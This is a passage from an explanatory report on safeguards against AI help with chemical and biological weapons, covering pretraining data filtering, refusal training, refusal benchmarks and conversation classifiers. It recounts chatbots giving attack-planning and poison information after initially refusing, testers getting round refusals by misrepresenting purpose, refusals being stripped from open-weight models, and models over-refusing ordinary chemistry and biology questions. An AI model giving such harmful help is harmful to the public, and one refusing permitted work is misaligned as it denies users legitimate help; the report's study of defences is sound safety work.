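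The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some of these users received step-by-step guides which, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow. It adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

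According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI says that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it tells the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. It banned the accounts in question but did not report them to law enforcement, which American law does not generally require. The newspaper found that people had also sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

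A guide that people "could follow" may be easy to read but still contain wrong steps, or leave out the practical skill whose absence held back most participants in the 2025 laboratory trial. According to Pearl, scientists and defence experts checked the answers for accuracy and helpfulness. This makes the evidence better than a count of requests alone, but the experts judged the text rather than the results of following it.

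Hundreds of people are also a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 500 people would be fewer than one in a million. A small share can still matter when the possible harm is very large, because one capable attacker is enough. The count of hundreds also covers only people whom OpenAI or others noticed, so it leaves out anyone who disguised a request well enough or used an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can monitor its use.

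The number of people who meant harm could also be far below the number who asked. Novelists, students, worried parents and curious people all ask about poisons. OpenAI similarly notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence with ChatGPT in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts as well as dangerous ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it is to separate dangerous users from innocent ones. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, 500 of whom intend harm, and a monitoring system flags 90% of those 500 but also one innocent user in 100,000. It will flag 450 dangerous people and about 8,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged user in 19 will be dangerous. A company that reported everyone flagged would send the police thousands of false alarms. A company that reported only the clearest threats would probably miss some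 real ones, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

OpenAI seems to have begun referring more cases to law enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's statement that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many referrals concerned technical instructions rather than threats, or how the police judged them. The number may reflect a lower threshold for reporting as much as a rise in dangerous behaviour.

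### A covert test without a comparison group

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. All four initially refused requests but within 12 hours gave information that GAO judged largely viable, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* and press accounts of the full report, which appeared in November.

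MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators assembled the attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The answers contained factual mistakes, including inaccurate maps, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. The GAO checked whether the information could help with planning and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

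OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators added. The company reran the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that this model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The GAO's report did not verify OpenAI's check. Google said the tests used earlier versions of its models, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said they had since strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic conceded, in a letter quoted in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request.

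The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO's test had too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare chatbots. A broader test gave a similar result. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tried ten chatbots on 18 violent scenarios, with testers posing as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Both tests show that the versions tested did not refuse reliably, but neither shows how much their answers would have helped an attacker.

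Anthropic's most important objection was that the GAO had not shown that the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. This undercuts a headline claim in its summary, which says that the information was not new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours but did not time anyone doing the same work with a search engine, so the "weeks or months" are an assumption.

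The assumption may be right, since chatbots helped novices a great deal with written problems in the computer-based trial of 2026. RAND's 2024 comparison of attack plans doesn't answer the question, because it tested models that are now old and measured the quality of the plans, not the time they took. An uplift trial that gave both groups the same deadline could answer it.

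## Removing dangerous material from training data

If a model's accuracy on a subject depends on how well its training text covers that subject, a developer can lower that accuracy by leaving the text out, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia questions. Data filtering for safety applies the same idea to dangerous subjects. The developer searches the corpus for material that could help someone make a weapon, discards it and trains the model on the rest.

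Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because further training can undo their refusals and expose the dangerous knowledge they learned. If that material was filtered out, a person who wanted the model to provide it would first have to teach the model the subject. The amount of protection depends on what the filter misses and how quickly the model can learn the subject afterwards.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

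The largest openly documented test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on filtered versions of it. The filtering was meant to reduce the models' knowledge of biology closely related to biological weapons, which they measured with WMDP.

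The researchers began with 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's developers had collected as examples of text to remove. A language model read the papers and listed their key terms. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and that the pipeline screened more than 400 million documents. A simple program searched every document for the terms and cleared about 90% of the documents. Those with two or more terms could go to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which judged the text as a whole. A news report about an outbreak, for instance, might contain two listed words but teach nothing sensitive. Because the slower classifier read only the flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

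The strong filter discarded every document flagged by keywords, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, richer collection used in the last phase of training. The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but used the classifier on the last-phase collection, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that many of the documents removed from the main corpus were harmless.

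Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the raw multiple-choice scores would have been a poor measure of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second set of 1,076 questions, on which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on the first set and near chance on the second. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear decline.

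### What happened when researchers retrained the models

To measure tamper resistance, the researchers continued training the models on the kind of biology papers that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (parameter adjustments) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than models protected by other means, and the amount of retraining was more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, which is useful to a company that wants to adapt a model to its own documents without accidentally weakening a safeguard.

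This is not much retraining in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They argue that the main obstacle is finding good text to train on. WMDP was already expensive to produce, and text about actual weapons would be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the difficulty of finding such text would stop anyone.

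Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, report that part of the resistance measured in these models may come from how their parameters are represented rather than from what the filter removed. Their runs stopped at 293 steps, so they did not repeat the full experiment, and they still think filtering can help. But O'Brien and colleagues had warned that stronger methods than their own might exist, and the 10,000 steps are best read as what the models withstood in one set of tests.

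Filtering failed outright when the information was in the conversation. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Evidently, a model trained on plenty of general biology can answer questions about a paper on a subject missing from its training data.

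O'Brien and colleagues doubt that giving the model a paper adds much danger, because anyone who can do so can also read it. Their argument is convincing for a single abstract but less so for fifty papers that contradict one another, which a novice may be unable to judge. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a field might also search it badly, as human beginners do, but they know of no direct test in large models. The smallest DeepSeek R1 model fits their suggestion, since it lacked the chemistry knowledge to write good queries.

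The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixing the results into the last phase of training. This often raised scores on the proxy questions instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better, which would mean that the questions partly measure something other than correct knowledge.

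### Removing words instead of documents

A page about farming may contain two sentences on a disease, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the entire page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources for models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject.

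A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to mark it as medical or not, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the model read the medical tokens, but the training procedure ignored its predictions of them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

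Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

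When asked open medical questions, the models did not admit ignorance, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering replaces correct answers with hallucinations, which gives some protection against attackers but could harm patients. Refusal training can reduce the problem. After the same refusal training, models trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and were no more likely to refuse ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think this is because these models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so they could learn to refuse the whole subject but not only a dangerous part of it.

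### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also removed medical text, but used some of it in training. A classifier ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens. The most medical of these, equal to 5% of the corpus, became negative examples. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, the researchers trained for one step in the reverse direction on the negative examples, making the medical text less probable.

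Glarou and Jaggi compared this with filtering alone and with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. The unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted text towards random values while keeping its representations of other text stable. To measure tamper resistance, they trained each model on biomedical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

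The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. The last three columns show how much the loss on correct answers to test questions rose compared with the unfiltered model, before any retraining. The filtering is meant to raise the loss on medical questions, and increases in other subjects are an unwanted side effect.

| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
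|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

The DETER model needed about 20 times as much retraining to recover as the document-filtered model. The advantage grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million. But the method slows relearning without making it difficult, since every model eventually recovered and 2.09 million tokens of retraining is about 0.01% of the text used to train the DETER model, or very roughly 15 to 20 books.

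### Why the durability figures are so far apart

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens, about 3,000 times fewer. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

O'Brien and colleagues asked the retrained models about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the models predicted the text of biomedical papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel, too little to contain much medicine. The unfiltered model used as the target had learned from educational web pages, with no extra training on biomedical papers, whereas the retrained models had been trained on exactly the kind of text in the test. Much of the quick recovery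 was therefore probably in style. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the models' loss on medical questions during retraining, but they did not use it to define recovery.

O'Brien and colleagues' models were also nearly seven times as large as Glarou and Jaggi's, and were trained on 550 billion tokens rather than about 20 billion. A small unfiltered model trained on little medical text sets a low target. But Glarou and Jaggi's test was stricter in one respect, because they chose the training settings that reached the target fastest for each model.

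Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 describes how much learning the filter prevented during pretraining, not how much longer recovery takes. When they measured retraining, it took about nine times as many tokens after their best token filter as after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, retraining after token filtering took only about twice as many.

The absolute numbers are not comparable between papers, but the ranking of methods within each paper is more trustworthy. O'Brien and colleagues' measure is more relevant to misuse because it tests facts rather than style. Neither paper tested whether a retrained model could help anyone carry out a procedure. A direct comparison would require retraining all the models on the same text and testing them with the same questions.

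### Filtering compared with unlearning

The three groups agree that unlearning after training is fragile. Casper and colleagues write that further training has repeatedly undone the effects of the best methods within dozens of steps, and that even the most durable methods last only several hundred steps in outside tests. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

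The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it. Rathi and Radford's RMU-treated model was at first much worse at medical text than their filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining started. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. The gap widened as the models grew.

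In Glarou and Jaggi's table, by contrast, the model treated with RMU needed about 1.5 times more tokens than the filtered one. The results differ because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, which measures what unlearning adds to filtering, while Rathi and Radford compared the two as alternatives.

Unlearning still has the advantage that developers can apply it to a finished model, whereas filtering has to happen before an expensive training run. It may also help where filtering fails. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Models that combined it with filtering resisted answering even when the relevant abstract was in the conversation. However, ordinary retraining quickly undid circuit breaking when it was the only protection, and no version withstood both retraining and supplied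 documents at once.

### The cost in neighbouring fields

Biology shares much of its vocabulary and many of its facts with medicine, so it shows how removing medical material affects a neighbouring field. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 and DETER raised it by 0.59. DETER's increase was about a third larger than document filtering's in biology, but more than three times as large in medicine. Token filtering and RMU raised the biology loss about twice as much as document filtering did.

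The side effects were worse in smaller models. In a model with 113 million parameters, DETER raised the biology loss by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small model has not yet formed separate representations of the two subjects, so training against one disturbs the other. Taking the reverse steps later in training made the models harder to retrain but, at some sizes, also did more harm to their biology performance.

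Losses are hard to translate into wrong answers. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss because models as small as theirs score near chance on many exams, so a biologist can't tell from their results how many more mistakes a full-sized filtered model would make. Rathi and Radford measured accuracy in their largest models and found that token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but didn't change scores in other sciences or the humanities.

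The choice of subjects makes filtering look easier than it would be for dangerous chemistry. Medicine is a large subject with a recognisable vocabulary and its own journals, and the neighbouring subject of biology has plenty of text of its own. Dangerous chemistry is a small part of chemistry with no clear boundary, and it uses the same laboratory techniques and often the same substances as legitimate work.

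### Dangerous chemistry and ordinary chemistry

Keyword lists work poorly for chemistry because the words are also common in harmless text. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search of multilingual training data for sensitive terms. Widely known chemicals appeared very often, mostly in contexts unrelated to weapons, so a filter that used their names would discard large amounts of industrial, medical and school chemistry. Some rare terms are much more clearly connected with chemical weapons, but many of their appearances were in languages other than English, and an English-only list would miss those appearances.

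The most relevant result from a developer is in Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on text from which a classifier had removed harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The filter lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Blind guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on school and university questions in chemistry and biology did not decline significantly at this setting, but those subjects declined most when the filter was more aggressive.

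Chen and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that developers can separate harmful from harmless data effectively. Their unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, whereas every model that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 scored above 50% on WMDP's chemistry questions. If the filter also removed a third of the above-chance score from a model that scored 75%, that model would still score about 58%, well above the human expert baseline. Nobody has shown that the filter would remove the same proportion from larger models, and the experiments with medicine suggest it might remove more.

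The figure is also a single combined score, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked on chemistry. It doesn't cover nuclear knowledge, which the filter targeted but WMDP doesn't test. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost ability.

Their results show that harmful documents are hard to separate from harmless ones, and that a classifier can do well on test documents but filter real training data poorly. They wrote test documents with a language model and found that a large model, given written instructions on what to flag, identified the harmful ones best. But when they used this large model to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model's WMDP score rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the test documents.

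Casper and colleagues, summarising the field, report that filtering seems to leave lasting gaps in a model's knowledge when it removes an entire scientific domain, but works less well on niche topics within a science. Chemical weapons are such a niche. A developer could filter out the documents that discuss them and keep the rest of chemistry, but the model would still learn the general skills of making, purifying and troubleshooting that experts expect to matter most to a novice. If the developer removed those skills as well, chemists would not want the model.

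There is probably less to filter out for nuclear weapons, since public text should already lack most of the secret engineering. The nuclear text in the corpus is mostly about textbook physics, reactor engineering and medical uses of radiation, which honest users need.

Other developers have released little to fill these gaps. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies mention filtering harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, ineffective, but they add that missing details make comparisons difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related text among its priorities. A common filter would let outsiders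 compare results from different models.

### Larger models and the people who need the knowledge

None of the detailed retraining experiments used a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Public chatbots are far larger, and larger models learn rare facts from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better as models get larger, but they covered only part of the range of model sizes and warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or work it out from harmless ones.

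Mistakes by the classifier make this more likely. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of its labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Discarding more text can compensate for these errors, and a large model can still learn the wanted subjects from what remains, but stricter filters lowered performance in every subject the two researchers measured. The developer of a chemistry model has less text to spare than the developer of a general one.

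Filtering also has no effect on models that people have already downloaded. If capable unfiltered models are freely available, someone seeking dangerous help can use one of them, and a single developer's filter mainly disadvantages that developer's own users. Filtering becomes more valuable as newer models become more capable than the old ones, provided most developers of open-weight models also filter their training data.

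Some people need the removed knowledge for safety. A poison-control doctor has to recognise the effects of toxic substances, an inspector has to know what a suspicious laboratory looks like, and a teacher may want to know which products must never be stored together. Since filtered models can give fluent wrong answers about the missing subject, these users might be worse off with a filtered model than with one that refused to answer. Chemistry chatbots already answer safety questions poorly, and a filter that discards text about hazardous substances could remove the warnings along with the dangerous instructions.

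O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a closed model a database of the removed material, because filtered models can still work from documents. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and train the missing material back into a separate version for vetted users, at a small fraction of the original cost. They expect the same retraining to remain expensive for an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's small recovery figures suggest that the difference between developer and attacker lies less in the price of computing than in who has the removed text.

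## Refusals, conversation filters and restricted access

Filtering dangerous text out of training data limits what a model knows. The other main safeguards restrict users' access to what the model has learned. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate filters that can block a conversation, and offer some models only to approved customers.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually comes late, after a model has learned its chemistry. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, documented the process for a chemistry chatbot. They listed 633 illegal or controlled compounds and 633 legitimate ones, and wrote requests for instructions to make each. Every training example combined a request with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For an illegal compound, the preferred answer was a polite refusal and the rejected answer was a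 set of instructions. Training then lowered this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected)) ] )

P is the probability the model now gives to an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, P equals P₀, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, if training triples the probability of the refusal and cuts that of the instructions to a third, σ rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to about 0.11.

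The formula makes the model less likely to reply with the instructions, but it does not remove the model's knowledge of chemistry. A model may refuse a question it could answer correctly, or comply and give a useless answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same parameters but refuse at very different rates, which shows how separate refusal is from knowledge.

A model deciding whether to refuse a request usually has only the text to go on. A question about how poisonous a pesticide is may come from a farmer, a doctor or a poisoner. Developers also differ in what they have their models refuse. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) put the same set of scientific questions, mostly about controlled substances, to four models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. An Anthropic restriction on discussing any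 chemical method of recycling plastic, a clear case of over-refusal, partly prompted the study.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only on illegal requests began to refuse legitimate ones too, so they balanced the two kinds in the training data. The resulting model blocked 96.1% of illegal requests and answered 63.7% of legitimate ones. LLaMA-2, their starting model, blocked 94.6% and answered 48.6%, while Claude 3 blocked 98.5% and answered 34.4%.

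The marking probably exaggerates over-refusal. Any answer containing a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous" counted as a refusal, so good instructions with a proper safety warning would have too. The test also used the same 1,266 compounds as the training, with the questions reworded, so it can't show whether the model would recognise a dangerous compound missing from that list.

### Known drugs and unfamiliar ones

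Wang and colleagues tested that ability in the refusal part of onepot-Bench 0. They asked 11 models how to make 282 substances, of which 50 were harmless and 232 were poisons, explosives, controlled drugs, chemical warfare agents or substances banned in sport. A further set contained 201 designer drugs, many of them chemically related to controlled drugs.

Ranking models by how often they refuse would put a model that refuses everything at the top. Wang and colleagues therefore combined two rates in an index:

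A = √(c × q)

Here c is the share of requests about harmless compounds that the model answers, and q is the share of requests about controlled substances that it refuses, averaged over the categories. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly every request about controlled substances, but also about 95% of those about harmless compounds. Its c was about 0.05 and its q about 1, which gives √(0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.22, close to the published index of about 23%. A simple average of c and q would have been 52%. A model that answers everything has a q of 0 and an index of 0.

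The table shows refusal rates at high reasoning effort, averaged over four ways of writing the molecule.

| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Controlled substances refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 63% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 2% | 16% |

GPT-5.5 had the best index on the controlled substances, at about 85%, just ahead of Fable 5 at 84%. On the designer drugs, Fable 5 scored about 80% and GPT-5.5 fell to about 67%. Both indices use the same c, so GPT-5.5's fall comes entirely from fewer refusals. The published figures imply that its refusal rates were roughly 77% on the controlled substances and 48% on the designer drugs.

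Some of that difference is arguably correct behaviour. Three of the 11 classes of designer drug are enhancement products that are not themselves controlled, such as certain peptides, and GPT-5.5 refused none of the peptides at high effort. A model that refused everything in the other eight classes and answered everything else would have an index of √(8/11) ≈ 85%. But this doesn't explain the whole fall. Even if GPT-5.5 answered every question about the three uncontrolled classes, it refused at most about two-thirds of those about the other eight, compared with roughly nine in ten for controlled drugs.

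Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 may be recognising known molecules more than assessing risk, much as a model can memorise a sentence without knowing the fact it states. A model that relies on a memorised list protects well against substances that regulators have already named but poorly against new variants, such as the thousands of molecules that the 2022 drug-design program proposed. However, a model that refused every close chemical relative of an illegal drug would be of little use to a medicinal chemist, because many medicines are such relatives.

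The test is a limited measure of danger. Wang and colleagues did not verify the chemistry in the answers, and the same models were poor at predicting which reactions work, so an answer is not necessarily useful. However, some replies revealed part of the chemistry before the model refused or a safety filter cut them off. At high effort, this happened in about 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on controlled substances. The table excludes these replies, so a high refusal rate can overstate how much a model withholds.

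### Teaching refusal without teaching too much of it

*ChemSafetyBench* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than 30,000 questions about some 1,700 chemicals, most of them on official lists of controlled or hazardous substances. Some questions requested instructions, while others asked for a yes-or-no answer about a chemical's properties or whether a particular use was allowed. Models from the smallest to GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the yes-or-no questions.

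Zhao and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. GPT-4o scored between 0.63 and 0.69, about the same as the 0.67 a model would get by answering "yes" every time on a balanced test. Vicuna, a much weaker model, came close to GPT-4o on both kinds of question, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to statistical bias. A model that can't tell whether a pesticide is poisonous has little basis for deciding what to refuse, and it may also tell an honest user that the pesticide is safe.

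*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard of a molecule from the intent of a request. Under this approach, a model should refuse only when the molecule is dangerous and the request seeks working instructions, because asking for the name of a toxic molecule or how to make aspirin is harmless. The researchers built a set of 3,702 examples around 618 hazardous molecules, covering harmful requests, legitimate questions about the same molecules, and ordinary chemistry tasks. They then safety-trained two specialised chemistry models, adding small classifiers that learned to predict hazard and intent.

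The table shows the results. A range covers two ways of presenting the molecule to the model.

| | Omni-Mol, before | Omni-Mol, after | ReactXT, before | ReactXT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests attempted | 50–92% | 0–2% | 46–83% | 9–12% |
| Legitimate questions about hazardous molecules refused | 2–5% | 1% | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary tasks refused | 0% | 11–16% | 0–1% | 35–38% |

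The training removed nearly all the harmful answers from Omni-Mol and did not make it more reluctant to discuss hazardous molecules. Calling over-refusal largely low is too generous, though, since a model that had refused no ordinary tasks now refused more than one in ten. ReactXT, which does a single kind of task, refused more than a third. With one way of presenting the molecule, the match between its ordinary answers and the reference answers also fell from 0.35 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. *SafeMol* suggests that ReactXT's narrow specialisation may be the reason.

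### What specialisation does to refusals

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data is harmless. Refusal is a learned behaviour, stored in the same parameters that later training adjusts. If a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of chemistry questions, all answered in full, the model can learn to answer any chemistry question, including ones it would previously have refused.

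The evidence that specialising a model in chemistry weakens its safety behaviour is suggestive but indirect. Before their safety training, Omni-Mol and ReactXT attempted between 46% and 92% of the harmful requests. *SafeMol* compares them with Llama 3.2 1B, a small general chatbot that attempted none. But Llama also refused every ordinary chemistry task, so its refusals are little evidence that it can tell harmful requests from safe ones. *SafeMol* also cites earlier studies in which adding images or other kinds of input to a safety-trained model weakened its safety behaviour. Specialised chemistry models also became worse at following instructions than the models they came from, which fits this pattern.

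A developer can repair accidental damage by mixing examples of proper refusal into the new data and then repeating the safety tests. *SafeMol* needed only about 3,000 training examples and adjusted a small set of added parameters.

Anyone can deliberately remove the refusals from an open-weight model. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that one altered version of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3 out of 100, down from 97, on a refusal benchmark run by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit.

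### How a conversation filter works

Refusal training isn't reliable even in a developer's own chatbot, as the Government Accountability Office's covert test showed. Developers therefore add conversation filters, separate classifiers that check requests and answers and can stop a reply. Users can't alter the filter because it runs on the developer's computers.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds conversation filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its original method, which begins with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the list allows college chemistry homework but not making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model writes many example conversations of both kinds, and the filter, a classifier, learns to tell them apart. The developers can change what the filter blocks by rewriting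 the rules and generating new examples.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the system used one filter for requests and another for answers. The filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computation by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate request and answer filters with a single filter that reads both together, because an answer that looks harmless alone can be harmful as a reply to a particular question. The filter checks the request first, then examines the answer in batches as the model writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through. Because it uses a fairly large model, it needs about 50% more computation than the two earlier filters.

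They offset the added compute by putting a filter that uses less compute in front of the original one. Suppose the first filter uses a third as much compute per conversation and passes the most suspicious 10% to the second. The average compute is then 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 of what the second filter would use on every conversation. The first filter can have a low threshold for flagging conversations, because a false alarm only leads to a closer check.

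The current version reuses computation that the chatbot has already done. As a model writes, it produces many numbers, called activations, at each step. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one odd word could get a whole reply flagged. It takes almost no extra computation and screens every conversation. United Nations University reports that it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. A larger classifier then checks those, and the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

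Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack method as a serious success if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| Filter | Attempts | Serious successes | Per million attempts | Computing cost (single filter = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 67 |
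| Single filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 100 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | under 2.5 |

The latest system clearly uses less computing, adding about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic according to Anthropic. The improvement in security is less certain because there were so few successful attacks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. No attacker in the programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from either two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did so, with substantial effort, against the version without the probe.

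Attacks that succeed also tend to make the model less accurate. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 49% and 32%. This helps the defender, but the gap between the two lower scores suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

### Who suffers the false alarms

During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Most of that traffic is unrelated to science, so the average is a poor guide to how often chemists are flagged. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fell among them, 5% of those exchanges would be flagged.

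Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus. In an informal, unreviewed test at launch, seconds0 gave the model 120 ordinary exam questions from MMLU. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 from high-school biology, but none from mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

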